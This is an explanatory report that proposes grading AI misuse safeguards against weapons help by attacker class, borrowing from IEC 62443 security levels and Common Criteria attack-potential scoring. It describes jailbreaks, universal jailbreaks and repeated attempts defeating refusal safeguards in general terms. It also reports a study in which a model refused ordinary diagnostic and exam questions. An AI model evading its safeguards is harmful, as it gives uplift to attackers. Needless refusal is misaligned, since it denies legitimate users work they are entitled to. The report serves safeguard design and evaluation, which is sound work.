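# Grading AI misuse safeguards by attacker capability: IEC 62443 security levels and Common Criteria attack potential

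## Why security standards describe protection by the attacker it should stop

A security standard is a published set of requirements that a product or organisation must meet to claim a stated degree of protection. Two widely used families of standards, IEC 62443 and Common Criteria, grade that protection by the attacker it should withstand. IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, chemical plants and transport networks. Common Criteria covers IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. AI developers build safeguards to keep users from getting help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and they also need a way to state how strong those safeguards should be. Grading them by attacker is one option.

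### Random failure and deliberate attack

Engineers usually measure reliability by how often a component fails. They express this as a mean time between failures or as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system does not work when needed. Both measures appear in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of how engineers argue that a system is safe. Safety standards build on such numbers and define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, which uses one word for both safety and security, traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for writing safety into standards. According to the paper, safety risk typically comes from hazards, malfunctions and operator errors, not from an adversary who has a goal and can adapt.

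Failure rates work for accidents because faults occur regardless of the damage they will do. Relays wear out at roughly the same rate as they always have, so past frequency is a fair guide to future failures. Backups help for the same reason. If two independent devices each fail once in a thousand demands, both fail together about once in a million. Neither argument applies to an attacker, who looks for the weakest point, tries again after a failure, and moves on to the second device after defeating the first. The two failures are then no longer independent, so the one-in-a-million figure does not hold.

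Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* distinguishes coping with random error, which it calls programming Murphy's computer, from coping with a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will, which it calls programming Satan's. In one of its cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine noticed, withdrew money from other people's accounts, and taught other criminals to do the same. At least two trials followed, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. A count of past malfunctions would have given no warning of this attack, because no component had broken and the encryption had held.

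A failure rate based on experience can stop being valid once an intruder can cause the failure. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Peter Ladkin gives the example of a protective device in a large building that cuts the power when current leaks. Suppose it malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis accepts that rate. An intruder who gets in through a smart meter can make it malfunction today, and again tomorrow after someone has reset it. The hazard now occurs daily, so the analysis no longer applies. Ladkin argues more broadly that whether a known weakness leads to harm depends on whether somebody has the will and the access to exploit it, and that these social facts can change while the engineering stays the same. He would therefore grade security risk by what is possible: whether anyone knows of the weakness, whether a working method of exploiting it exists, and whether there is a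 way to get that method into the system.

An early attempt to put numbers into IEC 62443 itself ran into this difficulty. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, describes a draft of one part of the standard that scored the likelihood and the impact of a threat from 1 to 5 each and multiplied them to get a risk R. It then set the required security level by the formula

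level = min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A risk of 8 gave level 1 and a risk of 9 gave level 2. The draft failed its vote. One fault, in Braband's account, is that the scores only rank things. "Likely" scored 4 and "unlikely" scored 2, but nobody had shown that the first is twice the second, so the product has no clear meaning. The more serious fault was that the formula produced a degree of risk reduction, while the rest of the standard defined its levels by the type of attacker, and the draft did not explain how the two related. Braband also gives the general objection: targeted attacks do not happen at random, and the whole threat picture can change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known.

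Security work still considers likelihood. A white paper from the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops IEC 62443 jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines risk as consequence times likelihood. It divides likelihood into the system's vulnerabilities and the chance that someone has the skills, resources and motivation to use them. That chance is hard to estimate. According to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), deriving a probability of attack from an attacker's motivation is difficult, except at the two extremes.

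Grading protection by attacker lets engineers work without an estimate of how often attacks will succeed. They specify an attacker and ask whether the protection would stop that attacker, which a tester can at least try to find out. The grade does not cover how many such attackers exist or when they will strike, so whoever decides how much protection to buy still has to judge that.

### The two families of standards

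IEC 62443 grew out of concern about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States. ISA set up the responsible committee in 2002, and the series now applies to building automation, electric power, medical devices, transport, and process industries such as oil and gas. It sets requirements for plant owners, equipment suppliers, system integrators, and service firms. Suppliers can have their products and development processes certified. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes the four security levels as a way to match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. They run from IEC SL 1, for casual or accidental violations, to IEC SL 4, for highly motivated attackers with extensive resources.

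Common Criteria serves buyers who cannot inspect a product themselves. A licensed laboratory examines the product against a written statement of its security properties, and a national scheme issues a certificate based on the result. Governments and other organisations often require a certificate before they buy, as the Common Criteria Users Forum's *What is the Common Criteria?* notes. The Common Criteria website lists 18 countries that issue certificates and another 18 that accept them. The arrangement among them is meant to let a buyer in one country use a product certified in another without a second evaluation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises treating a certificate as only one part of a risk assessment, alongside factors such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

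IEC 62443 sorts attackers into classes by their means, resources, skills and motivation, whereas Common Criteria scores attacks. A Common Criteria evaluator takes a particular way of defeating the product and adds up the effort it needs, including time and expertise, and the total is the attack potential. An attacker class is easy to state before anything exists to test, since it only requires a view about who the attacker is. A score is easier to check because a test team can record the effort an attack took, but it doesn't show who would be willing and able to make that effort.

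### Safeguards against the misuse of AI models

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops a model's users from getting help with serious harm. The British government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of its recommendations to developers, distinguishes measures that act on people who already have access to the system from measures that keep people out.

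Two measures act on people who have access. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block material that looks dangerous. Both also sometimes block legitimate requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right things in biology, describes developers as torn between blocking broad areas of the subject and leaving so much open that misuse becomes easier. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused to diagnose standard inherited metabolic diseases and to answer ordinary medical exam questions. Anthropic describes its biology and chemistry classifier as aimed at content that could help malicious actors, but the study could not establish whether that classifier caused the refusals. Because overly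 broad safeguards hinder legitimate users, a developer needs some way to decide how strong safeguards need to be, rather than making them as strong as possible.

Access measures begin with account checks, which establish who a customer is. Vetted access reserves the riskiest capabilities for people with a demonstrated need, such as researchers at known institutions. Some systems depend mainly on these controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological foundation models, which learn from biological data, cannot refuse a request because they have no representation of the user's intent. Developers also monitor use after release and ban accounts that show signs of misuse. Most combine several of these measures so that if one fails, the others can still prevent misuse. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers are now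 adopting this layered strategy.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most requests in a harmful domain, so its finder does not need a new one for each question. The finder can also pass it to people who could not have discovered it themselves, as with the bank card trick. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after release, because new jailbreaks can weaken protection that was adequate at release.

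The safeguards are meant to limit uplift, which is the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause harm from using an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The results so far depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task at the bench. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available at the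 end of 2026.

### Three classes of attacker

Uplift also depends on where a person starts. Musheno compares the path to a weapon to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, such as money, training, materials, laboratories or staff. AI can supply some of the missing rungs, mostly information, so the same model creates different risks depending on who uses it.

An attacker class is a category of adversary defined by resources, skill, motivation or some mix of these. Three classes cover most of the discussion about AI and weapons:

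- A **novice** is a person with basic technical training. This is the figure behind OpenAI's warning, quoted in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats.
- A **skilled individual** is a person or small team with relevant expertise, for example a trained microbiologist. Such people need less explanation and may want help with a few specific obstacles.
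- A **state programme** is a government-backed weapons effort. It already has scientists, facilities and legal cover, and may gain mainly in speed or concealment.

All three describe skill at making weapons, which is different from skill at getting past a safeguard. An attacker may have one without the other, like a competent microbiologist who doesn't know how to jailbreak a model, or an expert at jailbreaks who has no laboratory experience. This split doesn't arise in quite the same form in IEC 62443 or Common Criteria, because an attacker who defeats a control system or a smart card has usually done most of what he set out to do. A person who defeats an AI safeguard has obtained information and still has to use it.

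### What "robust" leaves out

*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that the model turned down. Like the failure rate of a relay, it doesn't account for an attacker who keeps trying, so a high rate doesn't show that the safeguards are robust. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal, or much worse, because a single answer may be useless without twenty others.

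So the same safeguards could be robust against a novice who gives up after an evening and weak against a small expert team with three months to spend. The second key update reached a similarly mixed verdict. According to the summary on the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* page, safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks, so a developer and a critic could each accurately quote part of the finding.

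A more useful statement would name the attacker, the time and the outcome to prevent. In an invented example, a novice who works for a month with publicly available information should not obtain a complete and usable protocol for producing a given pathogen, and no more than one in fifty test participants may succeed. A tester could show this to be false. It is also a design target, which specifies before a safeguard is built which attacker it must withstand, for how long and with what allowed failure. The allowed failure is still a rate, but it applies only to a fixed attacker under fixed conditions. The AI Security Institute makes a similar recommendation, asking developers to write down what their safeguards must achieve, including the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind.

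This leaves two questions. Can attacker grades like those in IEC 62443 and Common Criteria set design targets that a developer can build to and a tester can check? And do the categories of novice, skilled individual and state programme match the people and governments that actually seek such weapons?

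## How IEC 62443 defines security levels by attacker

IEC 62443 describes the attacker for each security level in Part 3-3, which lists technical requirements for whole control systems. The table follows *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), and adds level 0, which some guides include.

| Level | Protection against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
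|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 0 | Nothing in particular | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL 2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL 3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| IEC SL 4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

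In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) rejects IEC 62443's SL 0 for safety-related systems because he finds it hard to imagine one that wouldn't need to withstand at least accidents and human error.

IEC SL 3 and IEC SL 4 assume attackers with the same means and skills, who differ only in resources and motivation. The definitions don't quantify any of these terms, for example by giving a budget, team size or working time, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a ransomware gang has moderate or extended resources.

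According to ISAGCA, a security level is formally defined as a measure of confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. This definition doesn't mention attackers, but Part 3-3 grades that confidence by type of attacker.

### Actor labels that guides add

Many guides match each level to a type of person or organisation, although the definitions describe only capability and motivation. PLCnext's *Security Levels*, a manufacturer's help page, assigns IEC SL 3 to experts who build targeted attacks for profit and IEC SL 4 to government organisations that attack regardless of cost. Accuenergy, another vendor, puts cyber criminals and hackers at IEC SL 2 and hacktivists at IEC SL 3. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a survey of standards, assigns IEC SL 4 to nation states that can develop exploits for flaws nobody else knows about. Its example is Industroyer,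 malware that hit Ukraine's power grid.

Accuenergy's table places criminals who attack for money at IEC SL 2, while PLCnext's places them at IEC SL 3. Under the standard's own wording, their level would depend on their skills and resources, which vary a lot. A government agency is closer to IEC SL 2 than to IEC SL 4 when it scans the internet with ready-made tools. Equating a state weapons programme with IEC SL 4 therefore relies on these guides' labels rather than the standard's definition, which refers to skills at attacking control systems.

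### Zones, conduits and the seven requirements

A plant rarely has one security level throughout. Its owner first divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment that share security requirements, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. Under the rules Braband describes, every hardware component, program and operator belongs to exactly one zone, and the engineer must identify all of each zone's connections. Two railway safety zones with equal requirements can communicate over a virtual private network, in which case the conduit consists of the gateways at each end and the link between them. If the zones have different requirements, the conduit may have to filter the traffic or let it pass in only one direction.

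*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), a study of networked indoor farming, sets targets of IEC SL 1 to 2 for field sensors and actuators, 2 to 3 for edge controllers and supervisory screens, 3 for site operations, and 3 to 4 for office and cloud systems. Because most of these targets are ranges, they don't specify which list of requirements applies.

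The requirements themselves fall into seven groups, which the series calls foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: holding each user to the actions they have permission for.
3. System integrity: preventing tampering with software, data and messages.
4. Data confidentiality: keeping information from people who should not see it.
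5. Restricted data flow: using zones and conduits to limit where data can travel.
6. Timely response to events: logging, detecting and reacting to incidents.
7. Resource availability: keeping the system running under attack or after a failure.

A zone can have a different level for each group, so its full security level is a vector of seven values in this order. IEC gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as an example, where the first 1 means the zone needs only IEC SL 1 for confidentiality. Braband explains that such differences are allowed because confidentiality often matters little in a safety system and encrypting everything can complicate testing and maintenance.

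With four levels and seven groups there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, or 5⁷ = 78,125 if 0 is allowed. The vectors are only partially ordered. A zone at (3,1,1,1,1,1,1) is neither more nor less secure than one at (1,3,1,1,1,1,1), so one vector is clearly higher than another only if none of its values is lower. For railways, Braband reduces the choice to four vectors. He fixes confidentiality and availability at 1, since they have little effect on railway safety, and gives the other five groups the same value because they depend on one another. His IEC SL 3, for example, is (3,3,3,1,3,3,1).

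The vector doesn't fully fit a definition by attacker, because its values can differ even when the attacker is the same. In a zone at (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), the fourth value, for confidentiality, is low because the owner thinks little harm would follow if a skilled intruder read the data. Each number therefore combines a judgement about the attacker with a judgement about how much one kind of failure matters.

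### Target, capability and achieved levels

The series uses the same scale for three types of security level. The target level (SL-T) is the level the risk assessment requires. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product can provide by itself when properly integrated and configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installed system has.

ISASecure, the certification programme based on IEC 62443, certifies the capability of products. A buyer can install a product certified at IEC SL 3 and still achieve a lower level, for instance by leaving its protective functions off. The same could happen if a developer tests an AI classifier at one threshold and runs it at another.

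A system's achieved level can also exceed what one of its components offers. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which is Part 3-3, doesn't require every component to support every requirement at the target level. Another part of the system can supply the missing function as a compensating countermeasure if the designers document it. This makes the scheme workable for plants with old equipment, where an owner can place a modern gateway in front of a controller that has no proper login.

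### What a higher level adds

Part 3-3 turns the attacker descriptions into requirements. A base requirement states a function the system must have, and a requirement enhancement strengthens it. Higher levels keep all the requirements of the lower ones and add more base requirements and enhancements.

The requirements for user authentication, for example, become stricter at each level. At IEC SL 1 the system must identify and authenticate its human users. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) notes that the component version of this requirement lets everybody in a role share one account. An enhancement at IEC SL 2 requires a unique identity for each person, so that the owner can trace an action to whoever took it. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists the enhancements for the next two levels. IEC SL 3 adds multifactor authentication,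 such as a password plus a hardware token, for users who connect over untrusted networks. IEC SL 4 extends this to all networks, presumably because an attacker with extended resources may already be inside.

For components, which have their own list in Part 4-2, ISASecure counts 50 requirements at IEC SL 1, 93 at IEC SL 2, 116 at IEC SL 3 and 122 at IEC SL 4. The step from accidental misuse to a weak deliberate attacker adds 43 requirements, while the step to the strongest attacker adds only six. These counts don't measure difficulty, since multifactor authentication everywhere may be harder to implement than several minor items. Still, the small last increase suggests that there are few security functions left to add against the strongest attackers.

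### How an owner chooses the target

Part 3-2 of the series covers the risk assessment. The owner defines the system, makes an initial estimate of its risk, and divides it into zones and conduits. If the initial risk is higher than the owner tolerates, the owner does a detailed assessment and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. The owner then documents and approves the requirements.

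Part 3-2 doesn't prescribe a method for getting from a risk to a level, so nothing has replaced the failed draft formula. ISAGCA says the owner must establish a method that fits the organisation's other risk assessments. The standard includes risk matrices only as examples.

Braband's alternative sets the vector by trial and revision. Every zone of a safety system starts at (1,1,1,1,1,1,1). The assessors list threat scenarios and place each in a matrix of likelihood and impact, assuming the IEC SL 1 measures are in place. For each scenario that is still intolerable, they identify which kind of protection is lacking and raise only those values. In his example, a scenario with weak authentication and poor management of user rights raises the vector to (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). Another, with an integrity problem, raises it to (2,2,2,1,1,1,1) and, if that isn't enough, to (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). After each change,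 the assessors review all the scenarios again because a measure against one can affect the others.

They can also start with an attacker. They might assume that the relevant groups need level 3, write down (3,3,3,1,1,3,1), and check this against the scenarios. Either way, somebody has to judge how much a higher level would reduce the risk of a given scenario, and the method doesn't measure this.

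### A worked example

In a hypothetical waterworks, one zone contains the controller that doses chlorine, the operators' screen and an engineering laptop. A single conduit connects the zone to the office network, and the controller's supplier uses this conduit for remote maintenance.

The assessors start with level 1 in every position. In their worst scenario, someone who knows control systems obtains a maintenance login and changes the dose. They judge this risk intolerable at level 2 and tolerable at level 3, so they raise identification and use control to 3. In another scenario, common malware spreads from the office and freezes the operators' screen, so they raise integrity, data flow and response to events to 2. They leave confidentiality at 1 because the dosing records are of no use to an outsider, and availability at 1 because staff can dose by hand if the controller stops.

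The controller is certified at level 2 in every group, but in this installation all the operators share one account, so the zone achieves only level 1 for identification.

| Requirement group | Target | Capability | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Use control | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| System integrity | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
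| Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Resource availability | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |

Individual accounts would raise identification to IEC SL 2, the highest level the product supports. To reach IEC SL 3, the owner could add a gateway in the conduit that requires a second factor from anyone connecting from outside. The engineer would then work through the other identification requirements at IEC SL 3, such as unified account management, and do the same for use control. The identification gap is a list of missing functions, and it would be wrong to call it "two levels wide" because the levels only rank attackers.

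### Attackers or consequences

Some practitioners think security levels should depend on the consequences of an attack rather than on the attacker. *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*, from Waterfall Security, a vendor of industrial security products, compares a mountain gin distillery with a 600-megawatt power plant. The distillery makes one batch a year and could go bankrupt if it spoiled. Misusing the power plant's controls could wreck turbines, endanger the public and cause outages over a wide area, whether the attacker was an amateur or a state. In Waterfall's view, the plant needs the higher level because of those consequences, regardless of the expected adversary.

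Waterfall traces the confusion to the standard. Part 1-1 tells owners to consider the likelihood and consequences of a compromise when they set a target level. But Part 3-3 repeatedly defines the levels by attacker, and many practitioners remember only Part 3-3.

The risk assessment addresses much of this objection. The ISA white paper defines risk to include consequences, so they help determine the target security level, and the attacker description explains what that level means. An engineer needs both, because knowing how many people a chlorine overdose would poison doesn't tell the engineer whether a password is enough to prevent one. The objection does hold against owners who skip the assessment, look at the table and ask only who would want to attack them.

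A draft European standard, prEN 50742, goes further in grading security by consequences. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes the draft's safety-related security levels, which grade how much a safety function needs protection from corruption. The lowest level requires no specific security measures, because the system is isolated or has no effect on safety. But the paper describes a possible top level, for very high exposure and critical safety impact, in terms of resistance to highly capable adversaries. Designers therefore still have to consider attacker capability when they specify how strong the protection must be.

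If AI safeguards against weapons misuse were graded by consequences alone, they would all get the top level, because the worst outcome is mass casualties whoever receives the help. The developer would still have to decide whether the safeguards should be designed to stop a novice or a state programme.

### Why industry advice starts at IEC SL 2

IEC SL 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, so a product can be certified without any protection designed for deliberate attacks. ISASecure's *Learn How to Protect Your Systems with ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2* reports that many systems are designed and certified to this lowest level. The ISASecure white paper recommends IEC SL 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components, and ISA (2024) promoted the recommendation when the paper came out.

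The case rests on the gaps that IEC SL 1 allows. A component at this level may leave remote sessions open indefinitely and its factory test interfaces unprotected. It may also be unable to authenticate itself to the rest of the system, which makes it easier for an attacker to impersonate. ISASecure has an interest in the argument because it runs the certification programme, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting ISASecure, since the definition of IEC SL 1 already excludes intentional violation.

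IEC SL 1 is close to an ordinary safety baseline. Braband counts 41 requirements for it in Part 3-3 and finds that safety standards directly cover more than half of them. Railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice, and most of the rest concern availability and traceability. Braband proposes including all of IEC SL 1 in the specification of any safety-related signalling system.

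A misuse safeguard deals with people who want harmful help, so its scale would have to begin at the equivalent of IEC SL 2. The equivalent of IEC SL 1 would be a student who comes across dangerous material without looking for it. A developer may well want to handle that case, but handling it well would not show that the safeguard protects against misuse.

### Four attributes on one ladder

The definitions assume that an attacker's attributes rise together. The table has two values for means, three for resources, two for skills and three for motivation, which allows 36 combinations, but the levels for intentional attacks describe only three. A dismissed engineer who knows the plant perfectly but has no money doesn't match any of these, and neither does a rich group that knows nothing about control systems.

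A German guideline for railway signalling from 2015, which Braband describes, separates two of the attributes. Assessors score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and read off a preliminary level:

| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific know-how | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended know-how | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The table gives resources more weight than skill. An attacker with extended resources always gets level 4, because money can buy the missing skills, while an expert with low resources gets no higher than level 3. If several kinds of attacker are realistic, the highest level applies. Assessors may then lower it by at most one level if the attacker would need access to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do little harm to safety. Motivation isn't scored separately,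 on the grounds that it depends on where the attack comes from and how easily someone could trace it.

Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, relate their scheme to the IEC levels but classify attackers on a grid instead of a single scale. One axis is capability, which can be that of an ordinary user, a developer who knows the internal structure, or an insider with access such as the manufacturer's. The other is effort, meaning the resources of an individual, an organisation or a nation state. The dismissed engineer fits this grid as an insider with an individual's resources. The drawback is having nine classes to consider instead of four.

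A single scale of attacker strength is still defensible when a designer only needs a cautious upper bound, since protection that stops a strong attacker should usually stop a weaker one of the same kind. The scale is less reliable for attackers who are strong in only one respect. Only empirical evidence can show whether resources, skill and motivation rise together among people who seek weapons.

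### Meeting the list and stopping the attacker

Under Part 3-3, an achieved level of 3 means that a design meets the requirements for that level, not that an attacker of that strength has tried and failed. IEC describes the document's aim as a common, minimum set of requirements for increasingly strict levels. Assessors use it as a checklist. They compile the requirements for the target, check whether the design is complete, and so arrive at the achieved level. The document specifies functions and lets integrators and suppliers decide how to provide them. It also states that it isn't detailed enough for designing a security architecture. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on deriving network access rules from threat analyses, similarly notes that a zone's level doesn't by itself determine which rule the conduit should enforce.

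The list can also be incomplete. The US National Security Agency's *Operational Technology Assurance Partnership* (2025), a study of smart controllers in national security systems, identified inadequately addressed security controls. The agency proposed additional requirements to the ISA committee for future updates of Part 4-2. A controller could have met every requirement on the existing list and still lacked protections that the agency considered necessary.

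Besides checking a product's security functions, ISASecure certification requires suppliers to follow a secure development process, which includes modelling threats to the product and addressing the problems this reveals. Part 6-2, a technical specification for evaluating components, appeared in January 2025. Its evaluation activities include security testing and reviews of documents and design (iTeh Standards, *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025*, 2025), but it doesn't prescribe particular tools for vulnerability or penetration testing (IEC, 2025).

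An IEC target level is an incomplete design target. It roughly identifies the attacker but doesn't specify how long the protection must hold or how often it may fail. For control systems, the list of security functions partly makes up for this, because engineers have long experience of what authentication and network separation achieve. AI developers have no comparable list with a known effect on each class of attacker, so if they copied only the level names, they would lack the requirements that give those names practical meaning.

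### Editions of 2025 and 2026

The attacker definitions still date from 2013. Standards.ie's *IEC 62443-3-3:2013* (2013) lists that edition of Part 3-3 as current, and the paper on network access rules still used it in November 2026. Waterfall Security reports that Eric Cosman, chair of the ISA committee, said on a podcast that a revision was in preparation and that the committee was re-evaluating the levels in light of problems like the one about consequences.

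Recent publications mostly concern evaluation and operation. IEC (2025) published Part 2-2, on protection during a plant's working life, as a specification in March 2025, and ISA (2025) published it as a technical report that December. Singapore issued its own edition of the risk assessment standard, *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (Singapore Standards eShop, 2026), which still sets a target level for each zone and conduit. A second edition of Part 4-1, on secure product development, finished a voting and comment stage in December 2025 (ISS, *IEC 62443-4-1 ED2*). In Europe, a draft amendment would align the component requirements of Part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The German standards body DIN opened its project for the amendment in July 2026.

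## How Common Criteria scores the effort an attack needs

An IEC 62443 assessor checks a design against a list of functions, while a Common Criteria evaluator also tries to break the product and calculates the attack potential of each attack that succeeds. Annex B of Common Criteria's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), explains the calculation. The product, with its stated boundaries and configuration, is called the target of evaluation. The developer describes it in the security target, which also states how strong an attacker the product should withstand.

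### The five factors

For each of five factors, the evaluator picks the category that fits the attack, then adds up the points.

| Factor | Categories and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month, up to six; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
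| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out.

Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when the attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. A team of proficient people still counts as proficient.

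Knowledge of the product means facts about its particular design. Restricted information is what the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical information is what only a few individuals know.

The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If a key changes every week and the attack needs two weeks, there is no window and the attack doesn't count.

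Standard equipment is easy to obtain, for example by downloading it. Specialised equipment, such as hundreds of linked PCs, takes some effort or money to obtain. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

Attackers can often substitute one factor for another; for example, an expert or a better tool may save months of work. The evaluator bases the estimate of how hard a flaw is to exploit on the combination that needs the least effort.

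Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. The developer considers motivation earlier, when choosing how much resistance to claim. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the necessary skills and equipment, while a capable attacker with little interest may not use what he has.

### From points to a verdict

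The vulnerability-analysis requirement, AVA_VAN, has five levels. A product at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 must withstand attackers with Basic attack potential. The requirement rises to Enhanced-Basic at AVA_VAN.3, Moderate at AVA_VAN.4 and High at AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator scores each successful attack and reads the verdict from this table:

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product still meets | Levels it fails |
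|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to .5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and .2 | AVA_VAN.3 to .5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to .3 | AVA_VAN.4 and .5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to .4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All | None |

A product fails if an attacker in or below the band it must withstand can exploit a flaw. In an example from the methodology, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to High attack potential, and the evaluator breaks the product with an attack worth 21 points. That score is in the High band, so the product fails and has shown resistance only to Moderate attackers.

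A flaw doesn't fail a product if exploiting it takes more effort than the claimed level covers. The evaluator records it as a residual vulnerability, with its source, the security requirement it would violate and its points for each factor. A product can therefore be certified at AVA_VAN.3 even though the evaluator knows how to break it, as long as the attack scores at least 14 points.

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker but require different amounts of searching. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks for weaknesses in public sources. AVA_VAN.2 adds the developer's design documents. From AVA_VAN.3 up, the public search should include conference papers and university theses, and at the top two levels the evaluator plans a methodical analysis of all the design evidence. A pass means only that the evaluator found no attack below the threshold, and a brief search could miss one.

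Whoever writes a security target can also use the tables before there is a product to test, to set a numerical design target for the effort an attack must require. They list the attacks that must not succeed, score each one and take the highest result. If that result is Moderate, the product needs AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

### A four-digit code

The methodology works through an example in which people log in to network terminals with a personal code of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs of consecutive digits. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit code, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Removing 14 rising or falling runs leaves 5,026, so an attacker who guesses needs 2,513 attempts on average. A limit on failed attempts slows guessing to about one attempt a minute, so the average attack takes just under 42 hours.

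A layman can do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so three of the factors score 0. The 42 hours fall into the "up to one week" category, which scores 1. The methodology gives a total of 1 and describes the attack as too easy even for a Basic rating, although its table starts Basic at 0.

The window of opportunity is harder to score. In the example, access to the terminals counts as easy, which is worth 1 point and would bring the total to 2. But easy access lasts less than a day by definition, and 42 hours would be moderate access, for a total of 5. Since nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long, an evaluator could also call access unlimited, which gives the printed total of 1. All three totals are below 10, so a product that relied on this code would fail at every level. If the totals were closer to a boundary, the same disagreement could change the verdict.

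### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score for the whole attack, but for smart cards, evaluators score two phases separately. The identification score covers the effort to create an attack and demonstrate it for the first time. The exploitation score covers the effort to repeat it on another copy of the product, using instructions from the identification phase.

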